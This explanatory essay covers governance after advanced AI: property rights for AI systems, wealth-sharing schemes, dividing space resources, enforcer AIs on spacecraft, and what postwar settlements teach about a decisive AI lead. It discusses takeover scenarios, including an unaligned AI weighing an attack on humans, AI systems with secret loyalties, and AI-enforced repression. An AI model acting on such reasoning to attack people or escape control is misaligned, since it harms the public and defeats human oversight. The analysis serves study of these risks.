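If AI systems became powerful without sharing human goals, people might need to make peace with them instead of just deciding how much authority to give them. Some legal scholars propose giving such systems the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, so their case doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

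Suppose humans and an AI system would each get 10 a year if they left each other alone. If one attacks while the other holds back, the attacker gets 15 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 5. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 5 instead of 10. A promise not to harm the AI needlessly would do little to change this.

Suppose enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, which raises the value of peace to 20 each, and an attack would end the trade. Neither side would then want to attack a peaceful partner, but each would still want to attack if it expected to be attacked. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Rights would therefore make peace possible but not guarantee it.

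The AI might have reason to trade with people even if it did every job better than they did. Suppose its main goal is to find prime numbers and it has a limited supply of chips. It could use a chip to control a repair robot, but using that chip to search for primes and having people do the repairs would serve its goal better. In exchange, it might give them a vaccine that took very few resources to design.

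Critics reply that this would not last. A factory owner can make more AI workers on demand, so machines might eventually do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. People would have little left to sell, and AI systems could end up owning nearly everything. A law could cap their wealth or give rights only to the first few systems, but the systems it capped or excluded would gain less from peace and so have less reason to keep it.

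The commitment problem would also return once the AI was strong enough to be sure of winning a war. Property rights therefore look most useful early on, while both sides would still lose a lot in a war. These rights might give people time to find out whether they can trust the AI systems they trade with, or to stop building stronger ones.

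## Proposals for dividing wealth and resources in space

If machines come to do most of the work, most people will have little they can sell for a living. Their income will depend on who owns the machines and whether the owners share what they earn from them. Researchers' proposals for sharing range from monthly cash payments to ownership of galaxies. All of these are benefit-sharing, because people don't have to prove they were wronged to receive a share.

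### Who would own the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the schemes by how much control citizens would have over capital, meaning the robots, chips, factories and company shares that produce the income. They leave aside how governments would raise the money.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | Who receives the income | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
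| Philanthropy | Private owners | Whoever the owners choose | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Everyone, as cash from taxes | A government stops paying, or firms escape its taxes |
| Universal basic services | Mostly private owners | Everyone, as free food, housing and care | The same |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Citizens, as dividends or public services | Someone captures the state |
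| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Citizens, as dividends | People sell, or a government confiscates |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can also shut machines down | Citizens | Someone disables the switches or threatens their owners |

Under a basic income, people control the machines only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it collects dividends even from a company that moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's supports public services. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares themselves, though the state might limit their right to sell. Kill switches would give people without jobs something like the power to strike, though Trammell and Ho admit that the switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

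People often worry that a basic income would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs its citizens. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the industrial revolution, perhaps partly because owners needed healthy, literate workers, who could then organise. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports many people whose labour isn't highly valued, especially the elderly. That is a fair point, but pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Permanently unemployed people would have fewer natural allies among those funding the basic income.

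A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give several reasons it might hand out shares instead. People used to living on wages may save too little. Concentrated ownership could endanger everyone else, particularly if the richest owners could turn their machines into drones. A single large fund can also invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

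These differences matter most under a government that still obeys its own courts, because shares are worth nothing if a leading actor ignores the register that lists them.

### What AI companies have promised

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, was an early proposal for AI companies to sign a binding promise, in advance, to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the output of the whole world. It applies the logic of an early deal to a company and the public. The promise costs a company almost nothing when it signs, because such profits are so unlikely.

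Suppose the clause takes 20% of profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $160 billion, which is $20 for each person on Earth. If it made $20 trillion, it would owe about $3.8 trillion, or $470 each. The clause would matter to ordinary people only if one company's profits were a large share of world output, and by then the company might be powerful enough to ignore it. The company could also reinvest its earnings and report hardly any profit.

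No leading laboratory appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the nearest equivalent until the company dropped it in 2025. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion and the cap had limited investors to $1 trillion, its nonprofit parent would have had $9 trillion. The 26% stake the nonprofit received instead would be worth $2.6 trillion, or somewhat more with the extra shares it was promised.

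Anthropic's founders have instead all pledged to give away 80% of their personal wealth, Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026. The sums could be very large, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

### Selling a claim too early

Ownership matters more as wages shrink. Dwarkesh Patel and Trammell have argued that once robots can do everything, "the share of total income paid to robot-owners will rise to 1". *Dos Capital*, a critical response, lists assumptions behind this prediction, including that governments will redistribute little and will always respect private property, however much one person owns. The prediction also assumes that people can invest sensibly in a world of minds far better than their own.

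Someone who sells a claim in such an economy may never be able to buy it back. Suppose two people each sell a share of the machines for $2,000, and the price of a share then rises by 30% a year, reaching about $27,600 after ten years. One has a job and has saved $3,000 a year, so she can buy her share back. The other can't, because he lives on a basic income that covers only food and rent.

Russia tried something similar in October 1992, when the government began offering every citizen, including children, a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, about a month's wages. Nearly all of the 148 million eligible people collected one. But prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 while the face value stayed fixed, and many families needed cash. Vouchers mostly traded for between $5 and $20.

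Many people sold their vouchers. Others used them to buy shares in the factories where they worked, or put them into investment funds, some of which collapsed or disappeared with the money. Prices at the voucher auctions implied that Gazprom, the gas monopoly, was worth about $230 million. In August 1997 the stock market valued it at about $40 billion. Vouchers worth $10 could have bought Gazprom shares that were later worth about $1,700, although ordinary Russians had little chance of getting them. The Russian stock market lost more than 90% of its value over the following year.

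Vouchers were only one reason that ownership of Russian companies became so concentrated. In 1995 the government also auctioned stakes in some of its best companies to banks that had lent it money, including 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped those auctions.

Russians who sold their privatization vouchers could still work, and average real wages more than doubled in the decade after 1998. People who sell their shares of space resources after AGI might not be able to earn a living by working.

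### How a lead could become permanent in space

A lead in AI models can disappear if progress levels off and followers catch up, but whoever reaches land in space first may keep it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system and then outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. Those resources include the sun's energy output, which is roughly a billion times what reaches the Earth.

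Suppose two powers each double their industry in space every year, and one starts a year earlier. Once they are using all the available sunlight, neither can grow any further, and the leader has two-thirds of it. With a three-year head start, the leader has eight-ninths. The split depends on how many times the leader's industry doubles before the follower begins. A three-month lead would give the leader only 54% if industry doubled every year, but 89% if it doubled every month.

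*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the owner of a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of satellites that captures most of the sun's light, would control the future because no economy on Earth could compete. This conclusion assumes that nobody could destroy the swarm while it was still small.

Existing law does not clearly prevent a land grab. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but a 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract there. Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined a 1979 agreement that called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind.

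The politics currently favour expansion. In June 2026 SpaceX went public and its founder, Elon Musk, announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in space, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026). On 3 November President Trump issued a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026). Its main statement, quoted in Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026), is that all of outer space is "the province of all humans" and open to settlement by American citizens, consistent with US law and the country's international obligations.

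The proclamation contains no orders or funding. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that "the province of all humans" fits the 1967 treaty but does not legally make space a global commons. The official American reading therefore allows considerable private ownership, even though the phrase sounds like a promise to share.

### Dividing the galaxies in *AI 2040*

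The AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI development describes a scenario in which each person receives a "citizen's dividend" tied to the growth of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The group kept its ideas about space in an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that an auction for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

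In the AI 2040 epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can trade them for assets on Earth. People who were rich before AGI can therefore buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this would turn today's distribution of wealth into permanent property rights. The critic would be grateful for a future as good as the one in the plan, but won't accept a permanent underclass, even one that is rich by 2026 standards.

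The post's main argument is that unequal shares of space could lead to very unequal lifespans. A second mansion adds little to a billionaire's life, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If people can turn energy into extra years, someone with one galaxy will live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. How bad this is depends on whether the trillionth year of a life is worth as much as the hundredth, which nobody is in a position to know. The critic's other argument, which doesn't depend on the answer, is that people who expect whatever they own at AGI to fix their position permanently have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand and to fight any safety measure that slows them down.

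A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that the rich could buy very much. If everyone received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, all the money on Earth might buy only a small minority of the claims. But a shortage of money could make the claims cheap. If buyers had $50 trillion to spend and four billion people wanted to sell, the average price would be $12,500. The Russian vouchers, which the critic also mentions, became cheap in a similar way.

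The critic suggests banning any sale, loan or long lease of the claims. Americans already can't sell their future Social Security benefits, and most countries ban the sale of organs. But the ban would also block some trades that would help both sides. The supplement already includes a less drastic version, a waiting period before people can sell.

The other suggestion is to hand out only the nearest resources now and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. The supplement mentions a similar schedule of 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Commenters on the post pointed out that people could gain a larger share in later rounds by making copies of themselves. The critic would count all the copies as one person, which works only if everyone agrees on when a copy has become a different person.

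Replying to a different criticism, a co-author of the plan wrote that advanced AI systems might be able to solve nearly all of these philosophical problems and that people should mostly leave them to the AIs. The epilogue was an attempt to describe concretely what the solutions might look like. Its property rules are therefore less of a recommendation, but readers will still remember the version with tradable claims.

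The commenters disagreed about whether people should be free to use their share as they like. One objection was that some holders might fill their galaxies with religious fundamentalists and have an AI keep every generation faithful. A defender of the plan answered that it forbids slavery and torture, that beliefs would drift over thousands of years anyway, and that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than religious wars. The claim about drift is the weak point of this reply. Human societies change partly because parents can't control what their grandchildren think, and a capable AI might be able to.

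*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the whole discussion. It calls the idea that people will trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies a failure of imagination, because property rights may not survive the transition to transformative AI. This is a good reason not to buy shares in the hope of a galaxy, but a weaker reason to ignore the rules of division, which may be very hard to change if property rights do survive.

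### Two treaties about unknown land

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Fifteen months later, in the Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal drew a line from pole to pole 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain took the lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. They had no map of the Americas, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea, so captains couldn't tell exactly where the line was.

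The treaty helped keep Spain and Portugal from fighting over the discoveries. But the people of the Americas had no part in it, and France and England did not accept it. Portuguese settlers later went far beyond the line, and a new treaty replaced it in 1750. Even so, the line is largely why Brazilians speak Portuguese today, though neither government knew Brazil existed when they drew it.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 took nearly the opposite approach to an unfamiliar continent. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. Under the treaty, the claims stayed as they were, and nothing anyone did while it was in force could strengthen them. The treaty also banned military bases and let members inspect one another's stations. Once it had been in force for 30 years, any of the main members could call a conference to review it.

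That date came in 1991, and nobody has called the conference. In 1988 the members agreed on rules for mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. If they had divided up the minerals in 1959, the ban would have been much harder to get.

Antarctica was an easy case because nobody could make money from its minerals. The same is still mostly true of space, which is an argument for agreeing on limits before that changes. Forethought suggests that countries could ban certain uses of space or require international approval for them. These rules might take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for science. Forethought thinks this clause might meet little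 resistance today because most officials consider such travel a very remote prospect.

Waiting would sacrifice very few resources. The expansion of the universe carries about one part in several billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach each year, so even a century's delay would lose far less than a millionth of them. Getting everyone to keep an agreement to wait is a more serious problem, since a leader that expected to get most of the solar system by moving first would be tempted to break it.

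### A guard on every spacecraft

Rules get harder to enforce with distance. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a government on Earth would learn of a crime there 2.5 million years late, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of rules wherever it lands. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

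Forethought assumes that settled stars could defend themselves fairly easily against conquest, but neighbours could not stop some other dangers in time. Settlers might burn up whole stars in a race to claim more of them. A cruel society could create suffering on an enormous scale. Someone might find a way to destroy the universe, for instance by triggering a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether physics allows this, but Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25% chance that it does.

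The nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage over its own colony. It would watch large factories and computers, stop anyone from building an AI that could interfere with it, and refuse to let another spacecraft leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. People could also ask it to enforce contracts with distant partners. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

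Forethought sees the proposal as a lock-in event. Rules that are too broad and hard to change could stop moral progress, and somebody will get around rules that are too narrow or easy to change. The colonists would also have to live under extensive surveillance. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the agreed rules.

A shared design could also have a flaw that affects every colony. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of failing. If every colony uses the same one, there is a 1% chance that they all lose their protection together. With a hundred independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Using many designs is safer if each failure harms only the colonies that use the failed design, but much more dangerous if a single rogue colony could destroy everyone.

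People on Earth could send the colonies new rules by radio, for example after a vote. But as the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages from Earth. The last update to reach them would then be permanent, unless their nightwatchmen were built to switch themselves off. Forethought wants people to decide on the design and the rules before any fast spacecraft leaves, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with it.

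## How far lessons from wars apply to an AI transition

A nightwatchman AI would keep the peace in its colony because nobody there could fight it. Most lasting postwar settlements held for other reasons. The loser could recover and fight again, so the winner had a reason to keep it satisfied. Winners also needed the losers as workers, taxpayers, allies and markets. Outside powers could guarantee the terms, and winners who feared a rival often had good reason to treat the loser generously. A decisive strategic advantage could weaken all of these reasons, though probably at different speeds.

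### Losers who could recover

The Allies disarmed Germany in 1919, and twenty years later it was strong enough to start another war. In Ikenberry's theory, a winner accepts limits on its power because it expects others to catch up. They usually do, partly because copying an invention is easier than making it.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why this might change. Once machines can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more machine labour, so bigger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose two countries neither trade nor copy each other, and each one's annual growth rate is *k* times its output. An economy that starts with output *Y*₀ then reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years. If the two start with outputs of 60 and 40 and *k* is 1/600, the larger grows at 10% a year at first and the smaller at 6.7%. After nine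 years the larger has 86% of their combined output, and less than a year later it has 98%.

No real economy could follow that formula for long, since it gives infinite output after ten years. Most economists also don't expect AI to speed up growth much. But the example shows how a loser could fall further behind every year without anyone attacking it.

Rearming could also be harder than it was for Germany. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack can disable the other side's weapons or take control of them. A country that lost control of its automated army this way would face its own weapons as well as the winner's.

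### Workers, taxpayers and trading partners

An occupying army depends on local clerks, police officers and railway workers, who can work slowly or stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this point to governments in general, which need people to pay taxes, staff the security forces and obey most laws without being forced. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to shoot. If AI systems did most of the work, the policing and the fighting, a government could manage without much of this cooperation.

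Oil-funded states are the usual comparison, because they need taxpayers less. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly well off by world standards, contrary to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, which says that most people in those two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty. The Saudi state pays for its citizens' schools and hospitals but holds no national elections. A leading actor might likewise be generous with money without sharing any power.

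*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that gives the population just enough to make revolt unattractive. Suppose a revolt has an even chance of success, and the population would end up with 60 of 100 units of wealth if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The elite then has to hand over 30 units. If AI-run police cut the chance of success to 2%, the elite has to hand over only 1.2. The model leaves out that real governments also share wealth out of habit, law or conscience.

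Trading partners would keep some influence for longer. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country leads, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, German workers might build robots with instructions from American AI systems, and those robots would be in Germany.

However, a threat to stop trading becomes weaker as growth gets faster. Suppose a break in trade cut the leader's output by two-thirds. Recovery would take nearly fifty years if its economy doubled every thirty years, but about seven weeks if it doubled every month and could keep growing without the missing imports.

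### Guarantors and rivals

Outside guarantees helped end civil wars because the guarantor could punish whichever side cheated. Nobody could punish an actor with a decisive advantage. Before the lead becomes decisive, the best guarantors are probably the countries in the chip supply chain. Forethought expects them to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, since chip factories take a long time to build. They could demand inspections or votes in return for supplies, but their guarantee would weaken once the leader could make its own chips.

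The Soviet threat gave the United States a reason to rebuild West Germany and Japan. A leader without rivals would lack that reason, but a winning coalition might have a different reason not to exclude the losers. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone who thinks ahead has a reason to oppose the first exclusion. Forethought doubts that the risk of being excluded later would restrain a coalition with a strong common ideology. That risk would do even less to restrain a single country, because its government could stop any group from breaking away.

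### What could make a settlement easier

Generosity could become very cheap for the leader. If its economy grew to a hundred times the size of today's world economy, 1% of its income, roughly the share of national income that Americans spent on the Marshall Plan, would be enough to pay everyone on Earth about $15,000 a year.

Abundance makes it easier to share income, but not control. A leader that gives its rivals a real say over its AI systems gives up just as much power however rich it is. Some goods may also stay scarce. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in an economy that looks prosperous. A guaranteed share of land or energy might then protect people better than a fixed income.

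AI could also improve inspections. An AI inspector might search a data centre and report only whether it complied with the treaty, without revealing any secrets. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, two countries could check that every military and police AI on both sides would obey their treaty. But better inspection helps only if someone can respond to a violation. A defeated country might learn within an hour that the leading country had broken the terms and still be unable to stop it.

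AI systems that constrain their owners are more promising, because the losers would not have to enforce the settlement themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that follow a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. In an automated army, such agents could replace some of the protection that human soldiers provide when they refuse orders.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the same ability to make firm commitments could be used for coercion. A leader could set its systems to cut off a country's electricity unless it paid, then truthfully announce that nobody could call them off. And a model trained to refuse to break a treaty will refuse only until someone with access retrains it. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post prompted by a discussion with Sam Altman, argues more broadly that trained-in guardrails can never replace democratic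 checks and balances. Both seem necessary, since somebody has to decide who may do the retraining.

### Lasting without being fair

If people can rebel, strike or call in a foreign ally, a settlement's survival is some evidence that they find it tolerable. Otherwise, it shows only that the enforcement works.

Suppose half of all settlements are fair, and that 80% of the fair ones and 40% of the unfair ones last fifty years. A settlement still in force after fifty years then has a 67% chance of being fair, up from 50%. Now suppose AI enforcement makes 99% of the unfair settlements last, while the fair ones end as often as before because people can vote to replace them. The chance that a surviving settlement is fair is then only 45%, so lasting fifty years is slight evidence that a settlement is unfair.

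The model of elites and revolt leads to the same conclusion. In equilibrium, nobody revolts whether the population gets 30 or 1.2, so a researcher who counted only outbreaks of fighting would record peace in both cases.

Repression used to take a lot of people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 residents, and a large network of informants. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. The regime also depended on people who could change their minds. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, border guards facing a huge crowd decided to raise the barriers.

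AI could remove that weakness. Forethought describes how a dominant power might preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AI system to enforce the constitution, store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. This would work equally well for a just constitution and a cruel one. Rulers could also use ten secure years to arrange another twenty, and those twenty to arrange forty, so they would not need permanent control at the start.

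Even sincere support might stop being informative. Forethought expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents or rulers may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictatorship might then not need to watch its subjects, because it would have designed them to approve of it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure because AI agents don't fear punishment and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. Rulers who can't control their own AI systems would certainly be in danger, but so would everyone else. Resentful citizens are a threat only if they have some way to act, and an automated police force would be there to stop them. Amadori and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the winner of an AI race would stay stable internally.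 Repression might therefore fail, but the risk that it would succeed makes durability a poor test of fairness.

Giving settlements end dates could restore some of the lost evidence. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution expired after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer was "an act of force and not of right". If people could safely refuse to renew a settlement, renewing it would show that they accepted it.

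### When the winner is a company

The winner in a peace treaty is usually a state, but the winner of an AI transition could be a private company. The closest precedent may be the English East India Company, which gained control of Bengal after a battle in 1757 and went on to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its territories until 1858, whereas a government might have only a few months to bring an AI company under control.

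If a company won, it would have to reach a settlement with its own government, and that government would have to reach another with the rest of the world. Studies of civil wars are a better guide to the first settlement than studies of wars between states, since the parties have to go on living in one country. If the government took control of the company in time, the government would become the winner, and the comparison with wars between states would apply again.

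An AI company could also take over a government. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has published a scenario in which the executives of one AI company come to dominate the United States and then the world. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties, so a government that bought them for its army might not know whom they would obey in a crisis.

Outgrowing everyone economically would be harder for a company. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of it and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its capital every month, to $512 trillion, to overtake everyone else. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion by the end of its lead. It later decided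 that faster doubling was more plausible, because an intelligence explosion in software could come first, but it still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow everyone else.

### Months instead of years

West Germany adopted its constitution four years after Germany's surrender, and the Western powers gave up most of their remaining control six years later. That gave people time to see whether the new system worked. If AI made technical progress ten times faster, a ten-year transition would include as much of it as a century would at the earlier pace.

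Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to AI speeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. AI could help with tasks such as drafting treaties or sorting through compensation claims. It would help much less with building trust, because people need to see promises kept over time, including when breaking them would be tempting.

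The difference in speed also makes the statistics less applicable. A study that counts five years of peace as a success is of little use for judging a settlement in which one side could go from a narrow lead to complete dominance within the first year.

Forethought suggests letting agreements expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would tie the deadline to the pace of progress. But whoever owned most of the computers could then bring the deadline forward or delay it.

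### Leads that leave rivals some leverage

The historical findings apply much more directly to a partial lead, in which rivals can still hurt the leader or withhold something it needs. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many jobs without giving any one actor the power to prevail over all others. If these supporters are right, any lead will be partial.

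Forethought's growth argument also allows for this outcome. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if other countries traded freely with one another, it could not outgrow them unless its share rose above half. Its share could rise that far, since an increase comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so countries outside that alliance are more exposed than its members.

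The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading. It would need to block spies, forbid its companies from selling the technology for profit, and keep rivals from taking its robots apart to copy them. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, even a published graph of the model's performance made similar systems easier to build. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort, perhaps after a small group had seized power.

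A partial lead gives the weaker side something to bargain with, but that leverage may not last, so the commitment problem remains. In *Crisis without Collapse*, institutions such as the right to vote preserve promises that an elite made under threat. Countries that still have leverage over an AI leader should therefore prefer concessions that would be hard to take back. For example, a data centre on their own territory, running models they control, is worth more than a promise of future income.

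The table applies this test to the main findings about past settlements.

| Finding | Mechanism | Under a partial lead | Under a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace often lasts longer after a clear victory | The loser cannot resume the war | Only in part, since rivals can still fight | Yes, but peace says little about fairness |
| Outside guarantees help settlements last | The guarantor can punish cheating | Yes, while the leader needs the guarantor's chips or fears its weapons | No |
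| Peacekeepers reduce the risk of renewed war | They reassure both sides and expose violations | Yes, if inspectors can keep up with AI progress | Barely, because nobody can respond to a violation |
| Power-sharing goes with longer peace | Each side keeps some means of protecting itself | Yes, if it covers chips and models | Only if the leader cannot take the shared power back |
| Victors sometimes limit their own power | They expect others to catch up | Yes | No, unless AI systems or the leader's own values bind it |
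| Generous terms lasted after 1945 | The victor wanted allies and markets and feared a rival | Largely | Generosity is cheaper, but the leader has less reason for it |
| East Germany's imposed order fell when Soviet support ended | Repression needed people willing to carry it out | Probably, though AI makes repression cheaper | Perhaps not, if machines do the enforcing |
| People often reject unequal offers or foreign rule | Refusal costs the stronger side something | Yes | People may still object, but refusal no longer changes the terms |
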